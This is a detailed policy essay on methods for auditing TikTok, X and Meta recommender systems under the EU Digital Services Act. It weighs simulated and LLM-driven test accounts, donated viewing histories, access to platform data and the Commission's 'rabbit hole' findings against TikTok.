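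Since then, auditors have tried several ways to make their accounts behave more like people. The easiest is to match how much people watch. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) gave each of its 20 accounts 88 videos a day, close to the average of 89.9 from an earlier study of real users. But an average user is a poor model for a user at risk. The 16-year-old in TikTok's holdout group watched about 540 videos a day.

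*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) based the script for its simulated accounts on a survey of 12- to 17-year-olds, who reported how they like and share videos on short-video apps. A survey is better than guessing, but respondents may not remember or admit which videos they linger on.

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), TikTok accounts began with searches that either expressed distress or asked for help, then engaged with mental-health videos or avoided them. This later behaviour affected their feeds more than the wording of the initial searches did. Avoiding the subject greatly reduced the number of mental-health videos, but potentially harmful ones continued to appear. The objection to scripts that watch everything on one theme largely doesn't apply to this result, because these accounts were avoiding the theme. Auditors could routinely run scripts that engage with a topic,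 treat it like any other, or avoid it, and report the range of results.

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. The accounts showed almost no interest in any video, scrolling on after a second or less. A language model classed about 23% of the videos shown to the French accounts as harmful, and 48.6% of those shown to the Italian accounts with a stated age of 19. These percentages are rough, because agreement between the model's labels and native speakers' judgements was only moderate. They also include sexually suggestive videos that TikTok allows for adults.

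Saffari and Pierri describe their findings as "upper-bound claims" about what the algorithm can serve, not estimates of what real users see. They are right to make that distinction, but "upper-bound" is misleading because a teenager who lingered on harmful videos would probably receive more of them than an account that rushed past everything. A program like the one in *AutoLike* (2025), which learns how to steer a new TikTok feed through its interactions, would be a better way to look for the maximum.

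The same audit illustrates how a finding about what can happen can be read as a finding about how often it happens. When the accounts searched for words such as "casino" or "nudity" in the local language, 35–56% of the results were harmful. Saffari and Pierri conclude that search was the dominant route to harmful content in their audit, ahead of the recommender. Whether this is true for real users depends on how often they search for such words. If 20% of the feed and 50% of the search results are harmful, search contributes more harmful videos than the feed only if more than about 29% of the videos a person watches come from such searches.

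Language models can also replace the script that controls a simulated account. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political attitudes. For each post, GPT-4o used the persona to select whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

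Each account used both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Toxic posts were 39% more frequent in "For You", making up about 5.4% of posts compared with 3.9% in "Following". The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, while right-leaning ones saw no significant change. A single figure for all X users would not have shown this difference.

Responding to what they read doesn't make these accounts representative of real users. All of them were new, and their instructions encouraged them to act on at least one post in five, which is a lot for someone who mostly reads. Morosini and colleagues reply that the accounts need only behave consistently, not exactly like people. Within each persona, they changed the apparent age, gender or location of some accounts but kept the instructions the same, so comparing the two groups removes any bias that GPT-4o adds equally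 to both.

That argument works only if the bias is equal. Averaged over all personas, age, gender and location had almost no effect. But 26 of the 252 estimates for individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and some of these effects were in opposite directions. If X's response to a user's age depends on how the user behaves, an unrealistic persona may show an effect that few real users experience.

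*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues that researchers should measure how realistic such agents are before relying on them. An auditor could give the model videos that a consenting person has already watched and compare its reactions with theirs. If the person finished 30% of the diet videos and the model finishes 70%, the model's feed will probably fill with diet videos much faster than the person's.

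Greater realism can also create ethical problems. Unlike an account that only watches videos, one that makes friends deceives other users as well as the platform. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a 2011 experiment in which 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users, who didn't know the accounts were fake. Morosini's agents wrote no posts, to limit their effect on other users, even though posting would have made them more lifelike.

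### Starting from real people

#### Data donation

Since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, most online services have let users download their personal data. In a data donation, users share some of it with researchers. The donors for *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) supplied 4.2 million records of TikTok videos they had viewed. Controlled accounts could hardly reproduce such histories, which reflect months of changing moods and interests.

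The records have gaps. TikTok's history doesn't include how long someone watched each video, so the researchers inferred it from when the next one began. A person who puts the phone down for two minutes may therefore appear to have been very interested in the video. YouTube's viewing history leaves out the recommendations that the user ignored. A list of videos alone also can't show whether the recommender, a search or a friend's link led to each one.

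Deleted videos are a less obvious problem, because leaving them out can make a feed look safer than it was when the user saw it. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) collected TikTok histories and left out videos that were no longer available. Suppose a donor saw 1,000 videos, 100 of which broke the rules, and TikTok later removed 60 of those. If 40 videos that followed the rules had also disappeared, the researchers would find 40 violations among the remaining 900 videos, or 4.4% instead of 10%.

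Donors are also not a random sample. The same project offered participants an extra $15 for their histories and recruited a group that resembled TikTok's users in age and gender. But two 17-year-old girls can have very different feeds, and the one whose history is more sensitive may refuse to share it. If 2% of teenagers have a feed dominated by dieting and they are half as likely as others to donate, they will make up only about 1% of donors, however many people the project recruits.

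Entry rules can bias a sample in the opposite direction. The addiction project accepted only histories that covered at least 90 different days, which excludes occasional users. It classed 27% of its participants as highly likely to be addicted, but that figure can't be generalized to everyone who has the app.

A donor can't consent for everyone in the data, because private messages also belong to the people who wrote them. The addiction project removed messages and IP addresses before it accepted a file, and let donors withhold their searches and comments. Viewing history can also reveal illness, religion or sexual orientation, and EU law gives such information special protection. Researchers would normally ask for explicit consent and collect only what the audit question requires. For minors they usually need a parent's consent too, which probably excludes some of the teenagers who most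 want to keep their viewing private.

#### Browser extensions

A browser extension can record a feed while the user is looking at it. It captures recommendations the user ignores, and it can save a description of each video before the platform deletes any of them. This makes it better than a donated history for measuring what the platform offered.

The main drawback is a narrower group of participants. Most people use social media in mobile apps, which an ordinary browser extension can't observe. Clément Henin, a researcher, told AlgorithmWatch that he expects only auditing enthusiasts to install such a tool, though he considers donated data more ethical. People who know someone is recording their screen may also avoid videos they would otherwise watch.

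A browser extension can collect far more than its users realise, such as posts that friends shared only with them. It should therefore run only on the pages under study, filter out other people's private information before sending any data, and let users pause it or delete their records.

#### Crowdsourced audits

In a crowdsourced audit, many people carry out tests or report what they see. If the auditor gives them all the same task, the method resembles a controlled-account audit with human operators. They can use ordinary phones, and a platform has less reason to block them. But they follow a script less exactly than software does, and if they use their own accounts, their different histories will affect the results. Assigning the tasks at random prevents those histories from favouring one side of the comparison.

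Users sometimes start such audits themselves. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and Twitter's automatic cropping tool cut out Obama, who has darker skin. Others shared the test widely, and Twitter later switched the tool off. Further examination confirmed that the tool favoured certain skin tones.

People discovered that fault without a representative sample. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how common a fault is, because people share striking failures and rarely post pictures that the software cropped correctly.

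Volunteer testers also need protection. Watching self-harm videos may upset them and change what TikTok recommends to them for weeks afterwards. Using a separate account keeps their own recommendations from changing. Because the videos may still upset them, the auditor also has to warn them beforehand and let them stop at any time.

#### Experiments that re-rank real feeds

None of these methods shows by itself how the ranking affects people. To measure that, researchers can change the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users and leave it unchanged for the rest. A browser extension can do this by intercepting the posts a platform sends and moving some of them down the page. Any later difference between the groups in what they see, click or report feeling should come from the new order.

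Morosini and colleagues mention browser-based interventions of this kind as an option for researchers without a platform's cooperation. They also mention switchback experiments, in which the same participants alternate between conditions. This design needs fewer participants because it compares people with themselves, but the effects of one condition may carry over into the next.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other but not with people who refused to take part. Suppose a new ranking of videos cuts the time spent on diet videos by ten minutes a day for vulnerable teenagers and by one minute for everyone else. If 5% of users but only 1% of volunteers are vulnerable, the experiment will show an average reduction of 1.09 minutes, while the average for all users would be 1.45 minutes.

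An extension can also rearrange only the posts the platform has already selected. If 20 of the 50 posts it receives are about dieting, it can move them to the bottom, but it can't determine which posts a different recommender would have chosen.

Platforms can change what their recommender selects and measure the effect without recruiting volunteers. In 2021 Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million users, which showed that its timeline favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries studied. Such experiments are very strong evidence of cause, but the company decides whether to run them and whether to publish the results.

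Academic researchers have to tell participants that they will alter the feed. They can wait until the end to explain the exact change, so that it doesn't influence people's answers. They could hardly justify showing teenagers more diet videos to see whether it hurts them. Experiments on harmful content therefore mostly test whether removing it helps, and adding it may not have exactly the opposite effect.

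### Matching the method to the legal question

Articles 26(3) and 28(2) of the DSA ban some forms of profiled advertising, so one proven instance is enough to establish a breach. The share of users it reaches may affect the penalty.

The objection that simulated accounts are unrealistic matters little here. A 15-year-old who watches only gaming videos is unusual, but the law protects her too. The auditor still needs many accounts to rule out chance and other explanations, but they don't have to represent Europe's teenagers.

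A platform might reply that an adult auditor ran the account and that no minor saw the advertisement. A regulator could answer that the platform treated the account as a minor's. A matching record donated by a real teenager would strengthen the regulator's case.

To meet their duties on systemic risks under Articles 34 and 35, platforms need to know how likely and how severe a harm is. Controlled accounts can show that a risk exists and which behaviour leads to it, but not how many people behave that way. Auditors can estimate that number from donated histories, provided they also investigate who declined to donate.

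| Legal question | What the auditor has to show | Most suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the platform profile minors for advertising? (Article 28(2)) | One proven instance | Controlled accounts that differ only in their interests |
| Does the non-profiled feed use personal history? (Article 38) | One proven instance | Controlled accounts with different histories |
| How many users does a risk affect, and how badly? (Article 34) | Frequency and severity | Donated histories or recordings from an extension |
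| Does the recommender contribute to the risk? (Article 34) | A difference between rankings | Re-ranking experiments or the platform's own A/B tests; counterfactual bots for what an account is shown |
| Does a measure reduce the risk? (Article 35) | The size of its effect and the number of people it reaches | A randomised experiment combined with data on use |

A safety feature that works in a test can still barely reduce a risk if few people use it. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* tested the "Youth Mode" of two Chinese apps, Douyin and Kwai, and found no harmful videos among the 5,863 collected on Douyin or the 2,688 on Kwai with the mode on. But few teenagers use it. If 5% did, and they would otherwise have seen as many harmful videos as other teenagers, even a perfect filter would reduce teenagers' total exposure by only 5%.

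## Combining behavioural tests with access to company data

An outsider can show that Douyin's Youth Mode filters out harmful videos, but has to rely on surveys or guesswork to say how many teenagers switch it on, while Douyin can look the number up. Company records also contain much else that an auditor needs to know about a recommender and can't learn from test accounts.

### What test accounts cannot reveal

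Suppose nine of 90 identical accounts receive far more diet videos than the rest. An A/B test would explain this, but so would a staged launch or a feedback loop that amplified the effect of a few early videos. Only the company's records show which group each account was in and what the company was trying to learn.

Test accounts can't count people either. The number of real users with a feed full of diet videos is in the platform's logs.

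The reason for a ranking is harder to establish. The video service from the beginning gives a weight of 1 to finishing a video and 4 to sharing it. For one teenager, the model predicts an 80% chance of finishing a diet video and a 2% chance of sharing it, for a score of 0.88. A cooking video, at 50% and 8%, scores 0.82. An outsider sees only that the diet video came first. Someone with the logged predictions can halve the weight for finishing and recalculate the scores, which gives 0.48 for the diet video and 0.57 for the cooking video. The diet video therefore came first because of the weight the company gave to finishing.

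This calculation explains only one ranking. If the cooking video had come first, the teenager might have watched it, and the model would have made different predictions the next time. Learning what a lower weight would do over a month requires an experiment.

Finally, a behavioural test can find a feed full of sad videos, but it can't show whether nobody at the company foresaw it or a team had been warning about it for a year. The difference matters legally because Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to assess their risks diligently, and Article 74 lets the Commission fine them for breaches committed intentionally or negligently.

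### What company records add

**Experiment records** are the best evidence of what a change to the recommender does, because the company randomly assigns large numbers of users to groups. In the earlier example, the margin of error was about three percentage points with 100 controlled accounts in each group. With a million users in each group and the same variation between them, it would be about 0.03 points.

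But companies choose what to test and what to measure. TikTok's holdout experiment could have shown how much its safer feed reduced repetition, but staff wanted to know whether it made the app less "sticky". An auditor also needs the complete list of experiments. If a company tests a useless safety feature 20 times, and each test has a 5% chance of a false success, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to show the auditor.

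**Exposure logs** record what the platform showed to whom and in what order, so an auditor can find long runs of similar videos and count the users who received them. Their main weakness is that the company supplies them, and it may have deleted old records or used a classifier that missed videos the auditor is looking for.

To check whether a company's logs are complete, an auditor can run controlled accounts without telling the platform, save every video they receive, and later request logs for a period and group of users that includes those accounts. If 5% of the records are missing at random, checking 59 known recommendations gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company left out an entire experimental group, the auditor would notice only if one of the accounts was in it.

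**Code and specifications** show which data a system can use. They could show, for instance, whether the non-profiled feed ever requests a user's viewing history. They are much less useful for predicting what a trained model will recommend, and the auditor has to confirm that the code is the version running on the live service.

**Internal studies** show what staff knew and which remedies they considered. *Measuring Risk*, a 2026 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments with internal documents that emerged in US lawsuits. Both companies present screen-time limits and parental controls as important safety measures. According to the documents, 1.5% of TikTok users enabled screen-time breaks between January 2024 and January 2025, and 0.15% of minors were enrolled in Facebook's parental supervision as of March 2025. Even if screen-time breaks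 halved viewing among the users who enabled them, total viewing on TikTok would fall by only 0.75%, assuming those users otherwise watched as much as everyone else.

Internal studies can also mislead. Staff may write a memo to win an argument with another department, and lawyers in a lawsuit quote the documents that help their side. Managers may stop commissioning candid studies if every one becomes evidence against the company. A regulator could reduce that temptation by treating a missing study as a failing in itself.

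### Who can demand the data

Article 40 of the DSA opens three routes to platform data. First, very large services must give the Commission and the national authority in the country where they are established the data needed for "regulatory supervision", and must explain on request how their recommenders work and how they test them. Second, Article 40(4) lets "vetted" researchers obtain non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. Third, under Article 40(12), researchers can apply directly to the platform for data that is already publicly accessible.

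The route for vetted researchers opened at the end of October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, but the regulator where the platform is established decides. For most of the large platforms, including TikTok, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" on the researcher's behalf, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The platform can suggest how to provide the data, for example in a secure environment, but the delegated act published on EUR-Lex doesn't require the regulator to follow its suggestions.

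In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications for data access. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research tool didn't reliably provide and for internal material such as moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026.

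The application failed on five of seven points. The team had not sufficiently justified the data and periods it wanted, or proved that it could keep the data secure. It also had not proved that its members were eligible researchers, because it submitted documents in a language that is not official in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the application like a research grant application, but it was a legal procedure under Irish law that needed the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

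Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained access at that point, a Commission official told Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. There was still no approval in mid-September, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a summary of a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS.

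Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns reports that these are still superficial, so a researcher may have to guess that a dataset exists and then justify needing it. While the rules were under discussion, researchers asked for data on A/B tests. A catalogue that left out these experiments would hide the records that an auditor of a recommender needs most.

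Access to public data works better but depends heavily on the platform. In March 2026 Bruns reported that X had rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the Commission's December 2025 decision against X found that charging for access can unlawfully restrict research, and that a platform can't turn people away merely because they belong to no institution. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out. However, public posts don't show what the recommender put in anyone's feed.

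### The Commission's case against TikTok

Regulators have got much further than researchers. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or effectively reduced the risk that its "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes", which are long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes these runs as harmful, especially to minors and vulnerable adults.

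Officials told reporters that their evidence came from examining about 20,000 videos, as well as data and internal documents from TikTok, with help from specialists in psychology, psychiatry and system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

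That is plausible, given what the Commission had to prove. The feed shows whether similar videos keep coming and whether a safeguard interrupts them, and TikTok's documents show whether it had studied the problem. The ranking code would have helped to explain why the feed behaves as it does, but a platform can breach its duty to reduce a risk regardless of what causes that behaviour.

The Commission reached a separate finding on each of three safeguards:

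| Safeguard | What it is for | Preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Breaks up runs of similar videos automatically | Ineffective |
| Feed refresh | Lets users start again with new recommendations | Helps only briefly |
| "Not interested" | Lets users reject a kind of video | Stops working after a while |

New York's allegations about the refresh and Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with "Not Interested" support the same conclusion. But the accounts in that experiment had started to watch the unwanted topic again. If the Commission's accounts did the same, TikTok can argue that its recommender was responding to renewed interest, a defence that would be much weaker if the accounts behaved neutrally and the videos still came back.

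The figure of 20,000 videos is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts they came from. Taking 20 videos from each of 1,000 accounts would give a far more precise average than taking 1,000 from each of 20 accounts, but such short feeds would be nearly useless for finding rabbit holes, which take time to develop.

Harm is the hardest part of the case. Psychiatrists can judge whether hundreds of videos about extreme thinness are likely to hurt a vulnerable girl, but neither their judgement nor a count of videos measures how many girls were hurt. The Commission may not need that number, because Article 34 is about assessing risks, including foreseeable ones. The Commission would need better evidence to claim that a particular change to the feed would improve teenagers' health.

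TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and pointed to its record of giving users control (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time, and make the controls easier to reach. It has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms to recommend content to children based solely on engagement. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

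### What TikTok offered as evidence

TikTok had described the same risk in its 2025 risk assessment, calling it "Concentrated Content". It acknowledged that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm their well-being even if every video follows the rules. Isola (2026) compares that assessment with the Commission's findings in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

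TikTok then rated the risk of rabbit holes together with several others, including excessive use and social comparison. It rated the whole category "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. These combined ratings don't show how likely TikTok thought a rabbit hole was, or how much it thought dispersion helped. TikTok also did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, writing only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

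To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion is for videos that don't break the rules, so as Isola points out, removals can't show whether it works. For the tools that users operate themselves, TikTok gave adoption figures, such as 2,619,937 people in the EU in March 2025, but these don't show what those people's feeds contained afterwards.

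TikTok could have measured repetition directly, for example by counting how often at least five of any ten consecutive videos concern the same sensitive theme, and comparing users with and without dispersion. If such runs occurred in 6% of sessions without dispersion and 4% with it, dispersion would be reducing the share of affected sessions by a third. TikTok could double its removals of rule-breaking videos without changing either percentage.

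A conventional auditor could have caught this mismatch without using the app, just by reading carefully enough to notice that the company had measured one thing and drawn a conclusion about another. But the auditor would need logs or test accounts to find out how often the runs occur.

### What secrecy costs

The Commission spent two and a half years developing its testing methods and keeps them secret so that platforms can't game them. The worry is reasonable, because a company that knew which accounts, devices and viewing patterns the Commission used could recognise the test accounts and show them a safer feed.

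But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the case from checking the script, the labels or the noise floor, all of which changed the results of the published audits. Independent researchers would struggle to tell whether a redesigned feed had improved, because they couldn't repeat the original measurement. Officials said they were also looking at rabbit holes on platforms other than TikTok, and the companies running those platforms can't test their own feeds against a standard they don't know.

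Most of these drawbacks seem avoidable. After its final decision, the Commission could publish the number of accounts, the viewing rules, the definition of each theme and the results for untreated accounts. It could still withhold account names, network addresses and the dates of future tests. TikTok would learn little that it hadn't already seen while preparing its defence.

Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that vetted researchers who obtain access to company data will be contractually forbidden to share it outside their team, so reviewers couldn't check the findings in the usual way. They suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. One option would be to let a second team rerun the analysis in the same secure environment, which would protect users' privacy but require another round of vetting.

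### Meta's numerical limits for housing advertisements

Regulators can also publish a numerical standard, as the US Justice Department did with Meta. In 2022 the department and Meta settled a lawsuit alleging that Meta's advertising system discriminated in choosing who saw housing advertisements. The system delivered ads rather than ranking ordinary posts, but it similarly predicted how each user would respond.

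Meta agreed to build what it calls a Variance Reduction System. For each housing advertisement, the system compares the people eligible to see it under the advertiser's settings with the people who saw it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 42% of the impressions, the variance is eight percentage points.

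In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets Meta had to meet by the end of that year. The variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by race or ethnicity. An outside firm, Guidehouse, was to verify Meta's figures periodically, and the court was to oversee the settlement until June 2026.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from the outside by buying real advertisements. They found that it reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

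They also criticised the targets for counting impressions instead of people. An advertisement shown once each to 1,000 men and ten times each to 100 women has balanced impressions, although it reached ten times as many men. Meta could also meet a target by showing an advertisement to fewer men, without showing it to any more women.

Guidehouse's role was to check whether Meta's figures met the agreed targets, which an outsider could hardly have done for every advertisement. Its role did not include questioning the targets. People who were free to do so showed, using only the tools available to any advertiser, that a company could meet the targets without giving anyone better access to housing.

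A similar limit for TikTok might cap the share of minors who receive long runs of videos on one sensitive theme. It should count people from the start, and someone other than TikTok should define the themes.

### Who should check what

Documents are enough, or nearly enough, to audit compliance with some duties under the DSA, but an auditor can't reach a sound conclusion about others without looking at feeds.

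| Duty | What records can settle | What needs a behavioural test | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer notices of illegal content (Article 16) | Whether replies were prompt and complete | Little, though test notices can check the records | Accounting firm |
| Explain the recommender (Article 27) | Whether the explanation matches the code and weights | Whether the user's choices change the feed | Accounting firm with technical specialists |
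| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Which data the feed requests | Whether accounts with different histories get different feeds | Technical auditor |
| Show minors no profiled advertising (Article 28) | Targeting settings and delivery logs | Whether an interest changes the advertisements | Technical auditor or regulator |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34) | What staff knew, and how many users were exposed | Whether the company overlooked a risk | Regulator, with vetted researchers |
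| Reduce those risks (Article 35) | The company's randomised experiments | Whether a safeguard still works weeks later | Technical auditor and regulator |

Accounting firms are well suited to the first row and have the staff to sample thousands of notices. Their dependence on the platform is a bigger problem for the last two rows, where the auditor has to decide what counts as a serious risk or a sufficient reduction. A regulator could design the tests and pay a university or specialist firm to run them. Vetted researchers, once granted access, could pursue risks that neither the company nor the regulator had thought of.

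Most of the cost of behavioural testing is labour. The team that repeated two TikTok audits needed roughly nine person-months, which comes to €72,000 at an assumed €8,000 a month. The 350 accounts for the advertising test would cost €3,500 at the €10 per account assumed earlier. Running the software again costs less than writing it, but the cost is still significant because TikTok's pages kept changing while that team worked. The platform bears much of the cost of extracting company data, but the applicant has to put in time and legal work. The Dutch team waited about 80 working days before its application was rejected.

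An auditor can save money by running behavioural tests before requesting company data. If tests on a few pairs of accounts suggest that the non-profiled feed uses viewing history, the auditor has the "reasonable doubts" that require further testing under the EU's audit rules, and can ask for the logged data requests behind those feeds instead of the platform's entire logs.

Company records can also help the auditor design a behavioural test. If they reveal a 10% holdout group, the auditor needs 89 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least five in it. Asking the platform to place five accounts in the group would require far fewer accounts, but the platform would then know which ones to treat well. It is safer to run the 89 accounts in secret and then request the group assignments of 10,000 users, with the 89 hidden among them.
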